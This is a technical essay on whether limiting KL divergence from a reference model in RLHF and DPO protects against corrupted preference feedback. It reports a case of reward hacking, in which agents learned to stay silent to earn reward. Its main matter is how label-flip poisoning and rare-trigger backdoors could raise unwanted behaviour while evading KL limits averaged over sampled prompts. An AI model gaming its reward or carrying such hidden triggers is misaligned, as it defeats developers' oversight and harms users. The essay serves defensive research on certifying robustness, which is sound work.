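# Does staying close to a reference model give provable protection against corrupted feedback?

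## Preference training, the reference model and what counts as a proof of protection

In preference training, a language model learns from judgments about which of two responses is better. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then on examples of instructions with good answers, and then on preferences, using a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments come from people the developer does not fully control, such as paid raters, customers and the staff of outside suppliers. Some of the judgments are wrong, and some could be wrong on purpose.

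Most preference training penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model, which is the model it started as. Developers adopted this penalty mainly to stop models from degenerating into text that scores well but reads badly. Limiting drift also seems to limit what false or malicious feedback can do. Whether anyone can prove this depends on how the training works and on what the proof is supposed to show.

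### From comparisons to scores

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response the rater preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual interface, in which raters see two responses side by side and mark on a scale how strongly they favor one. Before training, developers typically reduce this mark to a label that records only which response the rater favored. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one.

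To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption that connects labels to quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

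Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95 percent chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Real judgments fit this model loosely. Lambert notes that people's measured preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and that they shift with the number of options and the way an interface presents them.

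A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden scores. Developers usually build it from a language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. A flipped label swaps y_w and y_l, so it pushes the gap between their scores in the wrong direction. If the gap is already three points in the right direction, a flipped label pushes about twenty times as hard as another correct label would, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of about 0.95 for the flipped label and 0.05 for the correct one.

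### The penalty and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. It helps to think of the language model as a policy, π, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reference model is then another policy, π_ref, most often the instruction-trained model from which the preference stage begins. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

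maximize: average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term contains the KL divergence, which for one prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), with the sum over all responses y.

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model makes each response than the reference does. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. The order of the models matters: because the average is over the trained model's own responses, the penalty is large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference hardly ever gives.

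The penalty strength, β, sets how many points of reward the model must gain to offset one nat of drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it learned from, and because without restraint the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert adds symptoms of runs that went wrong, including repeated text and sudden switches of language, and describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026.

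The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π*, multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is optimal because, for a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

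In this example, a factual question has three possible responses. The reference model gives a full, correct answer 50 percent of the time, a curt but correct one 40 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, respectively. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359 for the full answer, 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the curt one and 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 for the false one. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.796, gives the third row of the table.

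| Policy | Full answer | Curt answer | False answer | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Trained, β = 4 | 57.3% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.01 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% | 0.15 |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 98.5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% | 0.62 |
| β = 1, scores of full and false answers exchanged | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | 0.26 |

*Invented numbers; own calculation from the closed form.*

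The last row shows the result of a successful attack on the reward model. The false answer becomes three times as likely as under the reference, and about fifteen times as likely as it would have been with honest scores, with a drift of only a quarter of a nat. Real training approaches the closed form by sampling responses and making many small updates, because nobody can compute Z(x) over every possible text.

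Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. They solved the closed form for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

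−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Minimizing the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The policy also serves as the reward model. The reference model and β still appear, but in the loss instead of in a separate penalty, and training is still exposed to false labels.

### Who corrupts feedback, and how much of it

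Corrupted feedback usually comes from carelessness. Lambert describes the people who label RLHF data as relatively inaccurate, and says that buyers should expect to discard a larger share of a supplier's early batches for poor quality. Corrupted feedback can also come from users. Chat products collect thumbs up and down or ask users to choose between two answers, and some developers train on the results. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that users of public models may be untrustworthy.

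Corruption could also enter through the suppliers of preference data. A small contract for human preferences costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, and the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Someone who compromised the supplier could corrupt every batch. Teams that cannot afford such a contract often use feedback from other AI models or off-the-shelf reward models, and would inherit any corruption in those.

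*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) points out that most work on robust preference training deals with random noise or shifts in the data, while an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Chosen flips can do more damage than the same number of random ones. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them on one medical topic where careful answers lead by one point, so that raters prefer them 73 times in 100. If raters get a further tenth of all labels wrong at random, the split on that topic falls to about 68 in 100 and the fitted lead shrinks from 1 to 0.78, so the careful answers still come out ahead. If an attacker instead uses the same 100 flips on the medical topic alone, the split becomes 27 in 100 and the fitted lead is −1.

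A threat model defines what the attacker can change and how much of it. In the simplest one for preference data, the attacker can flip up to k labels but cannot change the prompts or responses. Yang and colleagues let the attacker choose any set of pairs within that budget. The defender sees only the resulting dataset and an upper limit on the number of flips, and has no clean data to check against.

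An attacker may instead insert k pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds as few comparisons as possible to an existing dataset to bring the model close to a chosen target policy. The paper assumes a powerful attacker, who knows the whole setting and can always find two responses that differ in exactly the desired way. In its analysis of KL-penalized RLHF, the number of pairs the attacker needs depends on β and on the gap between the target and the reference, which is an early sign that the penalty has some effect on attacks.

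Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a defense for image classifiers, count insertions and deletions. A flipped label therefore counts as two changes, because the old record is deleted and a new one inserted. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use the same count for language models and preference pairs. Under this count, a guarantee against ten changes covers only five flips.

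A budget can also be a fixed fraction of the data. Bose and colleagues assume that each arriving record is poisoned with a fixed probability, as if a small share of a large user base were hostile. A fixed count of 100 flips falls from 1 percent of 10,000 pairs to 0.01 percent of a million, so collecting more honest data dilutes it. If the corrupted fraction stays at 1 percent, the number of corrupted records grows in proportion to the dataset, so collecting more data does not help on its own.

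Bose and colleagues also assume that the attacker is adaptive, watching the model change during training and choosing each poisoned record in response. Earlier attack studies had found that adaptive attacks can do considerably more damage than poisoning a dataset once in advance. The assumption also suits systems that developers retrain in rounds on fresh feedback. A bound that holds against adaptive attackers holds against static ones too, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. Such bounds are hard to get. Bose and colleagues set out a general framework, but they made the calculation tractable only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and left broader classes of learning algorithm to later work.

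### What a certificate is

A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every possible corruption of a stated size. Write D for the clean dataset and consider every dataset D′ that an attacker could make from it within the budget k. A certificate is a number B together with a proof that

damage(D′) ≤ B for every such D′.

The damage can be any quantity of interest, such as an error rate or a KL divergence. A guarantee can also state how large a corruption would have to be to cause a given amount of damage. For each image, Levine and Feizi certify a number of changed training records below which the image's classification provably stays the same.

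For text, Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties worth certifying. Stability means that the attacker cannot change any token (the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step). Validity means that the attacker cannot make the model produce any of a specified set of harmful outputs. If an attacker could reword a model's answers but never turn them into harmful outputs, such as instructions for mixing bleach with ammonia, the model would fail on stability and pass on validity.

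A certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the training setup, provided its mathematical assumptions are met. Ghitu and Wicker, as is normal in the field, assume an opponent who knows the architecture, the data, the training order and the settings. The bounds of Yang and colleagues cover log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features up to a normalizing constant, and they require training to stay within a fixed radius of the reference model's parameters. A large neural network may not meet these conditions, in which case the bounds don't apply.

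An attack experiment gives a lower bound on the damage that poisoned data can do, while a certificate gives an upper bound. People often mistake a defense's record of surviving attacks for a certificate, but a stronger attack may still succeed. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports such attacks against defenses that filter out suspicious training records. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper bounds on the damage under defenses that remove outliers, and paired each bound with an attack that often came close to it. One simple defense of this kind would have looked sound if tested only on two image datasets, which held up well, but on a dataset of film reviews, adding 3 percent poisoned data could raise the test error from 12 to 23 percent.

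Learning bounds are easier to confuse with certificates, because they are theorems. A typical one states that a model trained on n examples will, with high probability, perform on average within some margin of the best possible. It usually accounts only for chance in the sampling of the data or in the labels. Because it bounds an average, it can also miss a narrow attack. If an attacker targets one prompt in ten thousand, complete success lowers average accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Levine and Feizi distinguish guarantees for individual inputs from guarantees for a distribution of inputs, and they put the bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues in the second group. I would still call a bound on average performance a certificate of that average if it covers every corruption within the budget.

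### Differential privacy

One established kind of guarantee comes from a different field. Differential privacy limits what the output of a computation can reveal about any single person in the data. In the form that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, use, a randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and for every set S of outcomes,

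Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one record can raise the probability of an outcome from 1 percent to at most about 1.1 percent. The inequality holds regardless of who wrote the record or why, so a privacy guarantee is also a guarantee against poisoning. Applying it k times gives a factor of e^(kε) for k records, so ten records could raise the same probability to at most about 2.7 percent. Label differential privacy, a weaker variant, compares only datasets that differ in one label, so it covers a flipped preference.

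Zhang and colleagues observed that the closed-form solution of KL-penalized training closely resembles the exponential mechanism, a standard differential privacy tool that picks an outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. The only difference is the extra factor π_ref. This resemblance is a reason to expect a connection between the KL penalty and differential privacy.

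### Closeness to the reference and closeness to the clean result

"The corrupted model stays close" can mean two things. A distance-from-reference guarantee limits how far training can carry the model from its starting point:

KL(π_D ‖ π_ref) ≤ B for every dataset D,

where π_D is the policy that training on D produces. No attack budget appears in it. It would hold even if an attacker had written every label. A distance-from-clean guarantee limits how far a stated amount of corruption can carry the model from what clean feedback would have produced:

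KL(π_D′ ‖ π_D) ≤ B_k for every D′ that differs from the clean dataset D by at most k corruptions.

Yang and colleagues aim for a bound of this form, averaged over prompts, that holds for every set of at most K flips and every length of training.

A model can be close to the reference model but far from the model that clean training would produce, or the reverse. Suppose "close" means within 0.1 nats, and the reference model complies with a certain dangerous request half the time. Honest raters prefer refusals, so clean training reduces compliance to 1 percent. If an attacker flips half the labels on such requests, complying and refusing can end with equal scores, and the model still complies half the time. It is then close to the reference model but not to the cleanly trained one. If the developer instead uses a method on which flips have little effect, compliance might fall to 2 percent,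 which is close to the cleanly trained model but not to the reference model.

| Policy | Complies | KL from reference (nats) | KL from clean-trained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 1% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Corrupted, never moved | 50% | 0 | 1.61 |
| Corrupted, little affected | 2% | 0.60 | 0.004 |

*Invented numbers; own calculation.*

The model that never moved from the reference would satisfy any distance limit, even though the attacker has completely wiped out its safety training. The model at 2 percent and the clean-trained model both exceed a limit of 0.1 nats six times over, although corruption worsened the former's result by only one percentage point. That limit would have blocked the honest improvement along with any attack.

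The phrase "what clean feedback would have produced" also doesn't specify the training method. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the reference model is perfectly private, with ε = 0, and matches its own clean run exactly, but it is useless. Differential privacy alone cannot exclude such a procedure because it only compares a procedure with itself run on different data. Yang and colleagues instead compare their robust method on attacked data with ordinary DPO on the full clean data. They split the difference in training gradients into the bias that the defense introduces even when no labels are corrupted and the effect of the attack that the defense fails to remove. For the procedure that always returns the reference model, the second part is zero and the first part accounts for the entire difference.

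## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees, whatever the feedback says

The guarantee from a limit on KL divergence holds even if an attacker wrote every label, so its value depends on how much misbehavior a given limit allows. Suppose that on some prompt KL(π ‖ π_ref) is at most ε, and the reference model shows an unwanted behavior, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, with probability δ. The limit then puts a ceiling on p, the probability that the trained model shows the same behavior.

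### From nats to the probability of a behavior

To find the ceiling, sort all possible responses to the prompt into those that show the behavior and those that don't. The KL divergence then splits exactly:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = p·ln(p/δ) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ)) + drift within the two groups.

The first two terms are the cost of moving probability from one group to the other. The last is the cost of changing which responses are common inside each group. It is a weighted average of two KL divergences, so it can't be negative, and dropping it gives the event-probability bound:

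p·ln(p/δ) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ)) ≤ ε.

The left side grows as p rises above δ, so each ε sets a maximum p. If the reference model shows the behavior once in a million responses and ε is 1 nat, p can reach about 9.5 percent, 95,000 times the reference model's rate. At 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, p can reach 100 percent.

| Rate under the reference | KL ≤ 0.1 | KL ≤ 1 | KL ≤ 5 | KL ≤ 10 | KL needed for certainty |
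|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% | 20.7 |

*Largest probability of the behavior after training, with KL in nats; own calculation.*

A model can reach these numbers, so no better proof could lower them. It does so by raising the probability of every unwanted response by one common factor and lowering the probability of every other response by another. KL-penalized training produces exactly this policy when the reward is one constant for unwanted behavior and a lower constant for everything else. An attacker who wrote all the feedback could aim for such a reward.

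The table also shows that a behavior's rarity under the reference model gives little protection. A slightly weaker form of the bound, p ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/δ), shows why, since it depends on δ only through its logarithm. Even if the reference model produces a behavior one time in a billion instead of one in a million, the tighter bound still allows a probability of 5.9 percent at 1 nat. To keep a one-in-a-million behavior below one in a thousand, a developer would have to hold the drift on that prompt to about 0.006 nats, which would also prevent most useful changes. The bound gives no useful protection against misbehavior that is already common under the reference model.

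### Counting the drift over a whole response

The ε in the bound applies to the entire response. One can also measure KL divergence at each token, between the two models' predictions of the next token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) states that the divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. Even a small divergence of 0.02 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

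In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher in a 256-token chat and rewarded it when a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies as positive. The reference model was Mixtral, an open-weight model that had not been instruction-tuned. They limited the total KL divergence over the conversation to 10 nats for some agents and 20 nats for others. By the event-probability bound, a limit of 10 nats allows an agent to do with certainty anything the reference does once in about 22,000 conversations, and a limit of 20 nats allows the same for anything it does once in 485 million.

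The agents allowed 20 nats of KL divergence learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and students tended to stay silent when the teacher did. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the reference model also assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. The agents allowed 10 nats moved toward the same behavior but could not produce it every time. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chat and kept the total KL divergence fixed, which lowers the divergence per token, empty replies became no rarer with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence, and the bound supports this advice.

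Studies of models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, show the same uneven pattern. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the divergence between the trained and original models is largest near the start of a response and then falls sharply. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba reports in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) that more than 83 percent of token positions barely changed under one training method and more than 98 percent under a more restrictive one. Yet replacing a small fraction of the trained model's token choices with the original model's erased the gains from training. The team used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats at any position, so its figures don't convert into a total KL. But changes at a small share of positions can still add up to a large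 total. In a response of 4,000 tokens, 2 percent is 80 positions, and if the KL at each averaged 0.2 nats, the sum would be 16 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million behavior certain.

### A budget and a penalty

The event-probability bound requires a fixed ceiling on KL divergence. Standard preference training only penalizes divergence, so the policy drifts further from the reference model whenever the added reward outweighs the added penalty. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a behavior that appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses reaches even odds once it scores about 1.4 points above everything else, because 0.1 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 1.38. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so anyone who can inflate the scores can also weaken the penalty.

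Cohen and colleagues had this problem without any attacker. They first tried the usual constant penalty but could not find a value that worked. Once an agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent never started learning. They then built a network that takes the remaining budget as an input and cannot exceed it, which they describe as more robust than industry practice. Some developers instead adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. That makes a very large drift less likely, but training can still overshoot the target, so the bound's assumption isn't satisfied.

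The ordinary KL penalty has had modest results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares a learned reward with a second reward that stands in for the true one. Divergence from the starting model rose steadily during training. Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given divergence, but didn't measurably improve the second reward at that divergence. Some later methods omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for long chains of reasoning, does so on the grounds that such models can move far from where they started and don't need the restriction. That choice may suit mathematics, where the reward comes from checking an answer, but a training objective without a KL term doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model.

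If every reward lies within a range of width R, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective satisfies KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ R/β. The optimum must score at least as high on this objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its expected reward can be at most R higher than the reference model's, so its penalty, β times the KL divergence, can't exceed R.

### Averages over prompts and hidden triggers

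So far the limit has applied to a single prompt. Training objectives and monitoring tools average the divergence over many prompts. A limit on this average gives far less protection against an attacker who wants the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, called a trigger.

Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1 percent of prompts, and the attacker makes a one-in-a-million behavior certain on those prompts while leaving all others unchanged. The KL divergence is 13.8 nats on the triggered prompts, but the average over all prompts is only 0.001 × 13.8, or about 0.014 nats. If honest training moves the model by 10 nats, the attack raises the total to 10.014. A limit of 1 nat on the average could allow certain misbehavior on 7 percent of all prompts. If the trigger never occurs in the prompts the developer uses to measure the divergence, the attack adds nothing to the measured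 value.

Tightening the limit on average divergence is a poor remedy, because the average divergence an attack needs shrinks in proportion to the trigger's frequency. For a trigger found in one prompt in a million, the limit would have to be below 0.000014 nats to rule out complete success. To guarantee protection against triggers, the limit therefore has to apply to each prompt separately. Cohen and colleagues define their constraint this way, limiting the maximum divergence over everything the agent might observe. Sampling prompts can't verify this maximum, because the sample may not include the attacker's phrase, so the limit has to follow from how the policy is built.

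### A cap on odds when rewards are bounded

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective has this property, provided the rewards are bounded. Recall that the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then normalizes. It does so for each prompt separately. Let all rewards on a prompt lie between a and a + R. The responses that show the unwanted behavior gain at most a factor of e^((a+R)/β), and the others gain at least e^(a/β). The normalizing constant is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities:

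p/(1 − p) ≤ e^(R/β) · δ/(1 − δ).

Training multiplies the odds of any behavior on any prompt by at most e^(R/β). This bound holds even if the attacker wrote every label and chose the prompt.

With R/β = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, and a one-in-a-million behavior can rise to at most 2.2 percent. With R/β = 20, the multiplier is 485 million and the ceiling is 99.8 percent, which is almost no protection. The table compares this cap with what a KL budget of the same size allows.

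| x | KL of at most x nats | Exact penalty with R/β = x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% |

*Largest probability of a behavior that the reference shows once in a million responses; own calculation.*

The right-hand column is so much lower because KL divergence is an average over responses. A model that shows the behavior 9.5 percent of the time has a log-ratio of about 11.5 nats on those responses and about −0.1 on all the others, which averages to 1. A bounded reward limits the ratio for each response, so lower ratios on other responses can't make up for one that exceeds the limit. For the same reason, a trigger doesn't loosen the limit, and the behavior stays at or below 2.2 percent on triggered prompts too when R/β is 10.

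In real settings, R/β can be too large for the cap to be useful. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) lists penalty strengths from 0.057 to 0.32 for a set of training runs. At β = 0.1, a reward range of one point gives R/β = 10, and a range of two points gives 20. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a two-point lead means that raters prefer the response 88 percent of the time, so a reward model that captures any strong preference will need a wider range than the cap can tolerate.

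It also matters which rewards are bounded. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the true scores are bounded, but an attacker influences the fitted scores, which can grow well beyond the true ones unless the developer clips them or passes them through a function that levels off. The paper on transforming rewards uses the logarithm of the logistic function σ, which flattens out for high scores and so removes the incentive to increase KL divergence to improve a response that is already good. This function has a ceiling but no floor. A ceiling alone limits the rise in any behavior's probability to a factor of exp((r_max − r̄)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward and r̄ is the reference model's average reward on the prompt. An attacker who makes the reward model give very low scores to all the reference's usual answers lowers r̄ and loosens this limit. Clipping the rewards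 at both ends restricts how far r̄ can fall.

All of this applies to the exact optimum. The cap may not hold if training stops early or ends at some other policy.

### Other systems that cap probability ratios

Researchers in two other fields arrived at limits of this kind. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer out of concern about AI systems that pursue a badly specified goal. It ranks the actions of a trusted source, such as a human, by how well they serve the stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the central property that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. With q = 0.1, the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on the source, as MIRI's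 *New paper* (2015) explains.

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of responses moves the policy 2.3 nats from the source. A KL limit of 2.3 nats would let a one-in-a-million behavior rise to 20 percent, while the quantilizer holds it to one in 100,000 because it spreads the same amount of drift evenly over the responses it favors. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward, has a similar cap. It can return the behavior only if the behavior is among the n draws, so the behavior's probability rises at most n-fold, however corrupt the reward.

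Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best possible strategy among those with a comparable limit on cost. Carey shows that the guarantee depends on the unstated part of the goal. It applies when there is a limit to how much better an action can really be than its stated reward. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying the trusted source gives any guarantee. In Carey's experiments in three simulated environments, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the stated reward. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one environment, which wasn't the one for which the theory offered a guarantee.

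The second precedent comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model k-near access-free if, on every prompt, its output distribution lies within k bits of a "safe" model that never saw the copyrighted work. The safe model corresponds to the reference model here, because the suspect data could not have influenced it. Under the log-ratio cap, which they call maximum KL divergence, any event is at most 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. Under ordinary KL divergence, they can prove nearly the same bound only by assuming that the log-ratio stays close to its average for almost all responses, an assumption that fails when an attacker has made a rare behavior common.

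Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can meet this definition and still let a user extract training text word for word. In one construction, a fixed series of prompts recovers k bits of the data with each query. In preference training, the risk allowed by a cap on each response also adds up over repeated queries. If the cap is 2.2 percent per response, a user who asks 100 times could see the behavior with a probability as high as 89 percent. The reference model would have produced it in 100 attempts with a probability of one in 10,000. The cap still holds for every response, but a developer who expects a million attempts needs a cap well below one in a million per response to make the behavior unlikely ever to appear.

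A developer can also enforce a ratio cap after training, without having to trust the training. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that should stay on one topic. A large model proposes a response y, and a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted topic, assigns it a probability G(y) without looking at the prompt. The system rejects y if the large model's probability for it is more than 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is the allowance per token in bits. It tries up to T times before declining to answer. For every prompt, the probability that the system returns y is then at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

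The proof doesn't depend on how the large model was trained, so it would hold for one that learned from poisoned preferences. But the bound weakens as responses get longer. An allowance of 0.1 bits per token permits a probability ratio of about 1,000 over 100 tokens and about 10^30 over 1,000 tokens. Emde and colleagues tie the allowance to length because the log-ratios of good responses also grow with length. The bound stays useful only if the guide's probability for off-topic text falls faster than the permitted ratio rises. The bound also covers one response at a time, while a behavior may include a vast number of differently worded responses.

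### Catastrophic Goodhart

The limits on probability don't limit how much each instance of a behavior adds to an average, so a behavior that becomes only slightly more common can still dominate the average if each instance adds enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail in this way. The paper models the learned reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X, and examines what happens to V when training maximizes U.

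The answer depends on how fast extreme values become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls at least as fast as e^(−ct) for some c > 0, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every such exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and financial returns are an example of heavy tails.

Their first theorem states that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can make its average as high as one likes while keeping the KL divergence from the reference as small as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of all outcomes above a high threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c. Each of those outcomes has a value of at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference probability of exceeding t.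 With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose c = 10 and P(t) = 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A threshold of 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, and a threshold of a million requires 0.0003. With the light-tailed P(t) = e^(−t), both thresholds require about 10 nats, so raising the threshold does not reduce the divergence. A further theorem extends the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. The same construction reweights whole texts by their reward, and one can always convert the reweighted distribution back into a policy that works token by token.

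If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and the true utility is not, a policy can get an enormous learned reward while its true utility stays no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the training achieves nothing. The bound on event probabilities still holds, because the policy exploits the error ever more rarely, and a light-tailed utility can't change much when the divergence is small.

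A limit on KL divergence does not bound average harm if harm itself is heavy-tailed, so that a few rare responses could do nearly all the damage. The first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so an attacker could then raise the average harm indefinitely while keeping the KL divergence negligible. The KL limit guarantees a bound on average harm only if somebody can show that the harm of the reference model's responses has a light tail.

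The light-tail theorem shows that the true utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls toward zero, provided that error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which a mild dependence is enough to break the result. In the example, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error varies widely when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but selecting ever higher rewards brings the true utility back to zero, because the highest rewards come from mediocre responses with large errors. An attacker who flips labels on purpose also violates independence, by putting the errors where utility is low. The theorem describes only the limit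 as β approaches zero, and doesn't give the true utility at any particular β.

Kwa and colleagues then tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were consistent with either a heavy or a light tail. A search for high-scoring sequences found one about 1.9 points above the average, but it was too improbable to be useful for getting around the KL penalty. Producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

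The results are reassuring about honest training of those two models, but they concern the reward, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. The search could also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Neither experiment included a reward model trained on corrupted preferences, where the attacker would try to create high scores for texts that the reference model can plausibly produce.

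*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence during training, and speculates that this line might be an upper limit on reward. This fits the light-tailed case. If reward is normally distributed, a divergence of ε nats can raise its average by at most √(2ε) standard deviations, or about 4.5 at 10 nats. For heavy-tailed rewards, the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that no such limit exists.

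Kwa and colleagues themselves point out that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound has to apply to the reward of each response. They show that bounding only the average reward makes things worse. Once the average reaches its ceiling, the policy can still improve its objective by reducing its KL divergence, and the way to stay at the ceiling with the least divergence is to keep the rare exploits and lose the real improvements.

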